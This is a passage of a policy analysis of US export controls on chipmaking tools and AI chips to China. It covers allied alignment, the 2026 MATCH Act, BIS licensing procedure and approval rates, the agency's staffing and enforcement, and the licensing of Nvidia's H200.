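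McGuire, who worked on these controls at the White House and the State Department, recommended a countrywide ban on China getting any tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. Advanced factories use only wafers of that size, and BIS would not have to identify each new affiliate for the ban to work. The ban would also affect older chipmaking, because most factories making chips at the 90-nanometre level or below, a technology that dates from 2004, use such tools. McGuire saw this as an advantage. He cited a projection that China's share of the world's mature chip production would rise from 34 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2027, and feared that other countries would come to depend on Chinese chips. This is a serious argument for a new objective, but it goes well beyond closing loopholes in the existing controls.

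He also wanted BIS to apply its foreign direct product rules to tools from 33 allied countries that are now exempt, including Japan and the Netherlands. Each country would regain its exemption once its own controls fully matched American ones. McGuire and Wolf disagree about how long such a rule can last. Wolf says foreign companies can eventually remove American technology from their products. McGuire says toolmakers effectively cannot, because every tool contains an advanced chip and nobody can make such chips without American technology, a dependence Wolf acknowledges. McGuire has the stronger argument for the next few years, but neither man offered evidence about how long an alternative supply chain would take to build.

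Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, considered the controls on American toolmakers sound but thought their major shortcoming was that Washington had struggled to get allies to match them. The Dutch government still let certain Chinese companies buy some DUV machines for making older chips, and Ball said the machines were then stockpiled or moved to more advanced production lines. Japan let Tokyo Electron sell tools that do the same job as those American companies mostly could not sell. Ball called the result "the worst of both worlds" because American companies lose sales while China gets similar tools from their competitors, which makes the policy both counterproductive and ineffective in Wolf's terms.

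Ball said that American and allied companies are often still allowed to sell China the specialised parts it needs to build its own tools, including some parts of EUV machines. McGuire's evidence suggests that suppliers in other countries could easily replace parts withheld under a unilateral ban. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers, and manufacturers often design tools to accept parts from competing vendors. To close the gaps in controls on both tools and parts, Ball recommended diplomacy, followed by the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy did not succeed soon.

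### What the sales figures show

The Select Committee's report has the best numbers for testing these claims, because the five toolmakers gave the committee their sales data. China spent $38 billion on the toolmakers' products and services in 2024, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

The 2024 sales total is weak evidence of backfilling. According to McGuire, the three American companies made more than $20 billion of those sales, so over half the money went to the firms that backfilling supposedly hurt. The House Select Committee on the CCP did not allege that any of the sales were illegal. Many involved capable machines that the countrywide controls did not cover.

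Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese entities that American companies could not sell to, while their overall revenue from China grew by 50%. This is what one would expect if Wolf is right, although stockpiling probably explains some of the increase. China bought 90 of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

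Those purchases are evidence that the controls were less effective than intended, but not that they harmed American industry, because no American company makes competing machines. Tokyo Electron's sales of etching and cleaning tools are more relevant to the question of harm, since Applied Materials and Lam sell rival products. Even so, all the major toolmakers were getting about 40 per cent of their revenue from China, and some told the committee that they did not need the Chinese market for long-term growth. The figures support Wolf's claim that competitors gain from unmatched controls, but not yet his warning that those competitors could displace American companies.

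The figures also do not show whether it is better to persuade allies or compel them. The committee recommended "incentives and leverage", with the foreign direct product rule as a fallback. McGuire argues that compulsion works, citing a slowdown in American toolmakers' sales to restricted factories in the three months after BIS extended its extraterritorial rules in December 2024. But those rules exempted Japan and the Netherlands, so the slowdown does not show how either government would react if the United States blocked its companies' sales.

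### The 2026 bills

In early April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026) directs officials to ask allied governments for countrywide tool controls and a policy of refusing licences for exports to, and servicing at, certain Chinese facilities. Allies would have 150 days. If they did not make enough progress, Commerce would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies, according to the office of Sen. Kim, who is one of the sponsors. The Office of Sen. Ricketts (2026) adds that the bill includes a national security waiver if diplomacy needs longer.

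The deadline is short by past standards. Japan and the Netherlands took more than 150 days after the October 2022 rules to issue controls on listed tools alone, and some allies might need new laws to restrict servicing. The bill would also make the policy harder to revise. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes it as Congress's first major attempt to write such controls into law rather than leave them to the executive branch. Wolf has long argued that narrow technology controls need constant updating, which is easier for an agency than for Congress.

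The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills on 22 April, including its version of the MATCH Act. Lawmakers dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In July, senators planned to add the act to the annual defence bill with two AI chip bills, according to the Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The White House opposed all three, Semafor reported in August. By October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put ASML's at-risk sales at up to $9 billion.

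On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval negotiators needed. The negotiators had kept the 150-day period but softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than being banned outright from doing so. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

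## Licences, enforcement and the capacity of the agency

The softened servicing rule in the defence package would leave licensing officials to decide which repairs ASML and its competitors may carry out in China. Wolf thinks critics of BIS misunderstand what a licence is when they treat each approval as a gap in the controls, as they often do.

### What a licence means

In May 2023 Wolf told the House subcommittee that a licence is not a "waiver" of a control. To get one, a company must tell the government what it wants to ship, where, to whom and for what use, and explain why the sale fits the regulations. Officials then apply the EAR's review policy for that kind of export, so an approval is evidence that the sale is consistent with US policy.

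The review policies differ by item, destination, use and user. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse, and the applicant has to show why its case is unusual. Under a presumption of approval, they expect to approve the application unless they find a reason not to. Case-by-case review has no default, so officials weigh the facts of each application. Some policies require officials to deny the application.

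Wolf's advice about loopholes is to change the rules rather than criticise those who follow them. By the same reasoning, people who dislike a licence should generally criticise the review policy rather than the individual decision, provided that officials had the facts right.

This advice is sensible when the policy is definite. It is less useful for case-by-case review, because nobody can tell from the regulations alone whether a particular approval was what the policy intended. In such cases the policy is largely the officials' judgement, so it is hard to criticise one without criticising the other.

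### How agencies settle a disputed application

BIS issues the licences, but it cannot do so without the cooperation of the Defense, State and Energy departments. A disputed application can go through five stages:

1. Staff at the four agencies review the application. If they agree, BIS issues or refuses the licence.
2. If they disagree, an agency can send the case to the Operating Committee, made up of more senior career officials. Its chair makes a decision after hearing from the agencies.
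3. An agency that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries from the four departments have one vote each.
4. A further appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which is at cabinet level. Wolf says such appeals are rare.
5. The last appeal is to the President. Wolf suspected that no agency had made one for decades.

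In fiscal year 2021, BIS processed 41,446 applications. The agencies escalated 568 of them (1.4 per cent) to the Operating Committee and 80 of those (about one application in 500) to the Advisory Committee. Wolf chaired the Advisory Committee from 2010 to 2017 and said that almost all its decisions were unanimous. In his view, this means the other departments had either agreed to each licence BIS issued or chosen not to escalate it.

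An agency might not appeal a licensing decision because it is satisfied with the outcome, or because appealing is difficult. In January 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a report that took the second view. Agencies seldom escalate a case because they have only five days to do so, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*. The report called the system a "fossilized licensing bureaucracy" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

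Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of the head of BIS in 2019, went further in her written statement for the May 2023 hearing, saying that the BIS assistant secretary who leads the Advisory Committee may override the other agencies' votes (Nikakhtar, 2023). Wolf's account is closer to the formal rule, since the 1995 executive order that set up the process has the committee decide by majority. But BIS has an advantage one stage earlier, at the Operating Committee, because the chair comes from Commerce and an agency that disagrees with the chair has to appeal to change the result.

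### What approval rates can show

Witnesses and members at the 2023 hearing repeatedly cited a 98 per cent approval rate for BIS licences, according to WTTL's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*. Nikakhtar's statement reports that in 2021 BIS approved 35,630 applications, denied 707 and returned 5,109 without action. BIS therefore approved 86 per cent of all applications, and the rate reaches 98 per cent only if the returned ones are excluded.

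BIS may return an application because it contains a mistake or because the export needs no licence. Nikakhtar said that licensing officers had also returned applications to avoid disputes between agencies, and that some exporters then dropped the sale while others went ahead. She did not say how often this happened. If it was common, neither percentage is a good measure of what the government allowed.

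Wolf objected to the use of approval rates because companies rarely apply for licences they expect the government to refuse. Applications take time and money, and exporters can learn a good deal about their chances from the regulations. He said companies hardly ever apply to send China military or satellite-related items, for example. The main exception is a company that wants a formal refusal to show a customer why it cannot fulfil a contract. He added that the State Department approves most arms export applications because those exporters also rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

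Suppose American companies want to make 100 sales to a country. They know the government would refuse 30, so they apply for 70, and it approves 65. The government then adopts a stricter policy under which it refuses 20 of the sales it used to approve. In the first year companies still apply for all 70, but later they stop applying for the 20.

| Invented example | Sales wanted | Applications | Approvals | Approval rate |
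|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100 | 70 | 65 | 93% |
| Stricter policy, first year | 100 | 70 | 45 | 64% |
| Stricter policy, after companies adjust | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The stricter policy eventually cuts approved sales by almost a third, but the approval rate ends up only three percentage points lower. The rate falls sharply only while companies are learning about the change. This fits Wolf's rule of thumb that a rate below 90 per cent, together with more returned applications, means officials have become stricter than the written policy.

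Shepardson reported for Reuters that the government approved 69.9 per cent of China-related applications in fiscal 2022 and denied or returned the rest. China-related applications took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all applications. Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon official, told the 2023 hearing that BIS had approved 91 per cent of applications to send controlled technology to China in 2022. If Coonen's figure leaves out returned applications, that could explain much of the difference.

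Wolf is right that a high approval rate does not prove that officials are careless, but his argument does not show that the approvals were wise. In the example, the rate under the original policy would be 93 per cent whether none of the 65 approved sales helped the country's armed forces or 20 of them did. No one has a count of the applications that companies decided not to make, so the size of the effect is unknown.

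The Commerce Department's inspector general provides somewhat better evidence. Its auditors reviewed 76 of the 17,801 China licences approved between October 2017 and September 2022 and found none that violated the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. This supports Wolf's view that approvals generally follow policy, but the sample was small. Even if the auditors chose it at random, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 4 per cent, or some 700 licences. The audit also tested the licences against regulations that many critics wanted to change.

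### The May 2023 dispute over BIS

Coonen had spent nearly 14 years at the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon agency that reviews licence applications. He resigned in 2021 in protest at what he called "willful blindness" in export control policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Completely Failing' to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023). He told the subcommittee that BIS took a "business-first view" and approved applications unless it had specific evidence that the buyer would divert the goods, evidence that is very hard to obtain in China.

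He wanted a presumption of denial for all exports to China of technology controlled for national security reasons. He also wanted to give the Defense Department the final decision on such exports, and to give agencies up to a year, instead of 30 days, to review some requests. Wolf opposed giving any one agency a veto. He argued that the present system protects against outside pressure because, if one agency comes under improper influence, the others can stop a licence.

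Two months later, Coonen (2023) answered the self-selection argument directly in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*, written testimony to another House committee. He agreed that no company applies for a licence it knows it will not get, but called the point a "red herring". He said that companies keep testing the limits with slightly more capable products, and that once officials approve one, the precedent makes it almost impossible for them to refuse the next similar application.

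This criticism is stronger than the one based on the approval rate, because it describes how a policy could loosen without anyone rewriting it. It would also weaken Wolf's advice to concentrate on the written policy, but Coonen gave no count of such cases. He also said BIS removed conditions the Defense Department had asked for "with no push back from DoD leaders". If so, the Pentagon was partly at fault, since it could have appealed.

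Nikakhtar said that BIS's licensing staff needed "a complete culture shift", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*. She thought the bureau's enforcement officials took security more seriously. She also told the hearing that 81 per cent of the roughly 473 Chinese companies on the Entity List were subject to case-by-case review, according to extracts in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans*. In her view, this practically took them off the list. She added in her written statement that one listed company, the state-owned military aircraft maker AVIC, even had a presumption of approval.

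Nikakhtar's proposed remedy, a presumption of denial for every listed company, is the kind of criticism Wolf asks for, because it would change the rule. She and Wolf disagree more about whether officials have used their discretion badly under the existing rules. She inferred that they had, partly from denial rates of 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. Wolf's self-selection argument is a good reply to that inference, but not to her complaint about review policies.

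Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer and former Navy intelligence officer, was more concerned about complexity. She asked how rules could best protect American interests if following them took "a technical person, an economist and a lawyer". She wanted BIS to simplify its rules and spend more on classifying items properly. A year later, she told the US-China Commission that export rules were sometimes inconsistent, both internally and between agencies (Cinelli, 2024, *Testimony of Giovanna M. Cinelli*).

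Cinelli asked whether the new controls needed to be so complicated. Wolf acknowledged that they were very complex, but mainly replied that BIS needed more staff to explain and administer them. He also said that officials' work had become harder because commercial uses were no longer as easy to tell from military ones. More staff would help exporters comply, but would not settle whether the complexity was necessary.

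### Wolf's case for more resources

Wolf told the hearing that BIS needed at least double its budget, and suggested that Congress consider quadrupling it. His written statement explains that the bureau had to run the new controls on Russia and China on top of its ordinary licensing work. Each new rule meant answering questions from industry, investigating companies and consulting foreign governments. Yet the proposed 2024 budget for export control work was flat once he excluded computer systems and a separate programme on imported communications technology.

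He wanted the money to pay for:

- **data scientists and software engineers**, preferably with foreign languages, who could combine commercial trade records with government intelligence to find diversion;
- **engineers and scientists** who understand emerging technologies and can often earn more in industry;
- **enforcement staff** to follow up leads and work with allies;
- **compliance staff** to train exporters, since BIS's office for this was "extremely small".

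Wolf cited an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that $25 million a year for five years would significantly improve enforcement and speed up licensing. He warned that buying databases without hiring people to use them would only add to the staff's burden. He also asked for more money for the other agencies that review licences, and said intelligence agencies should give their staff a career incentive to help BIS.

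Coonen rejected the argument about money, at least for China. Under an agreement with the Chinese government, American officials have 180 days after a shipment to request a check on how the buyer is using it, compared with five years elsewhere. Nikakhtar said the checks last only a few hours and that Chinese officials closely control them. Both thought BIS should refuse most or all licences for sensitive goods until China allowed proper checks.

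Coonen is right that a larger budget cannot buy access to a Chinese factory, but much of the work Wolf wanted to fund, such as tracing resellers in third countries, does not depend on Chinese permission. Wolf also came to give the access problem more attention, and in 2024 he asked for a public report on how China's secrecy and anti-sanctions laws affect the US government's ability to judge the risk of diversion.

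Wolf proposed a Commerce Department office to study whether export controls work and report regularly to Congress. It would also identify controls that were counterproductive for American industry. The Treasury had created something similar for sanctions. Wolf said that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate any of its controls properly, and that officials made many decisions on "gut and anecdote and partial data".

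Such an office could settle some of the disputes in Wolf's testimony. It could measure how quickly foreign companies replace American suppliers, for which he had mostly anecdotes, and track what happened after BIS approved or refused a sale. It would struggle to find out how Chinese buyers used licensed goods. Its findings might also be less trusted if it belonged to the department whose rules it judged, an objection Wolf does not address in his proposal.

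### Staffing and enforcement since 2024

Later evidence has mostly supported Wolf on the agency's capacity. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a December 2024 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, described stagnant funding, computer systems dating from 2006 and too few checks on how buyers used American goods.

At the November 2025 hearing, Representative Julie Johnson asked about staff leaving BIS. Wolf attributed the gaps to wider restructuring and layoffs in the federal government, according to Medill on the Hill. He encouraged members to find ways to hire more subject specialists, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. He had already been asking for the bureau to grow in 2023, before these losses.

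Smuggling added to the pressure. In February 2026 Bill Huizenga opened a hearing on enforcement by citing a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Blackwell chips are more advanced than the H200, and the United States did not allow their sale to China.

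By July the administration was asking for nearly what Wolf had recommended. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended a request to raise the bureau's budget by $215 million, or about 90 per cent, to $450 million, according to Legis1. Kessler called his enforcement unit "overburdened" and wanted to hire more than 300 officers.

Policy as well as money constrained enforcement. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months and, under a trade agreement with China, had suspended for a year a rule that automatically extended the list's restrictions to listed companies' affiliates. Members of both parties complained that the administration was putting trade diplomacy ahead of enforcement. More investigators would not have changed either decision. Coonen and Nikakhtar's argument that BIS's priorities matter as well as its budget is stronger here than it was in 2023, although these priorities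 came more from the administration's trade policy than from the culture of the licensing staff.

### Nvidia's H200

The H200 is a good test of Wolf's 2023 rule about criticising the policy and not the licence. The analysis below applies his reasoning and does not report his opinion of the chip. His last known testimony was in November 2025, less than three weeks before President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

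At the time of the announcement, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Routine approvals under that policy would have looked much like "waivers", which Wolf says licences are not. In January 2026 BIS changed the policy to case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The conditions for exporters included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

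BIS therefore changed the published policy, which is what Wolf says a government should do when it wants different results. A licence that meets the conditions is consistent with that policy, so by his reasoning opponents should direct their criticism at the January rule, as many did. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that at a House hearing that week, former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger called allowing the sales a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The White House's top technology adviser defended the decision.

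Although the new policy followed the proper procedure, it is hard to reconcile with the old one. Since 2022 the stated aim had been to keep the largest possible lead in advanced chips, but the new policy allows sales of Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip to China. Officials review applications case by case and can approve many or very few, so the text of the rule does not determine how much computing power China will get.

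A licence sets a limit on what a company may send, and actual sales can be much smaller. By July BIS had approved about $10 billion of H200 licences, but Kessler said that only a very small quantity of chips had shipped. At the 2023 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Brian Mast, complained that BIS had approved $100 billion of licences for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in six months. That figure was also for licences rather than shipments.

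The government's share of the revenue raised a separate legal problem. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of weaker AI chips to China. Trump announced a 25 per cent share for the H200. ECRA bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

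In January 2026 the administration turned the H200 payment into a 25 per cent import tariff. The chips come from factories in Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive. The administration can argue that this is an import duty and has nothing to do with the licence application. Opponents can reply that the chips enter the country only because the licensing rule requires it, so the exporter is in effect paying for permission to export. The tariff is easier to defend than a direct share of revenue, but the objection remains. Nvidia has the most obvious grounds to sue, but little reason to challenge an arrangement that reopened the Chinese market.

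The payment also makes it harder to treat a licence as evidence that an export fits security policy. Giving the Treasury a quarter of a sale's value does not reduce any danger the sale poses to national security, and a safe sale could be licensed without the payment. People in allied countries who already suspected the US government of using chip controls for commercial gain now have another reason to do so, whatever the courts might decide about the payment.
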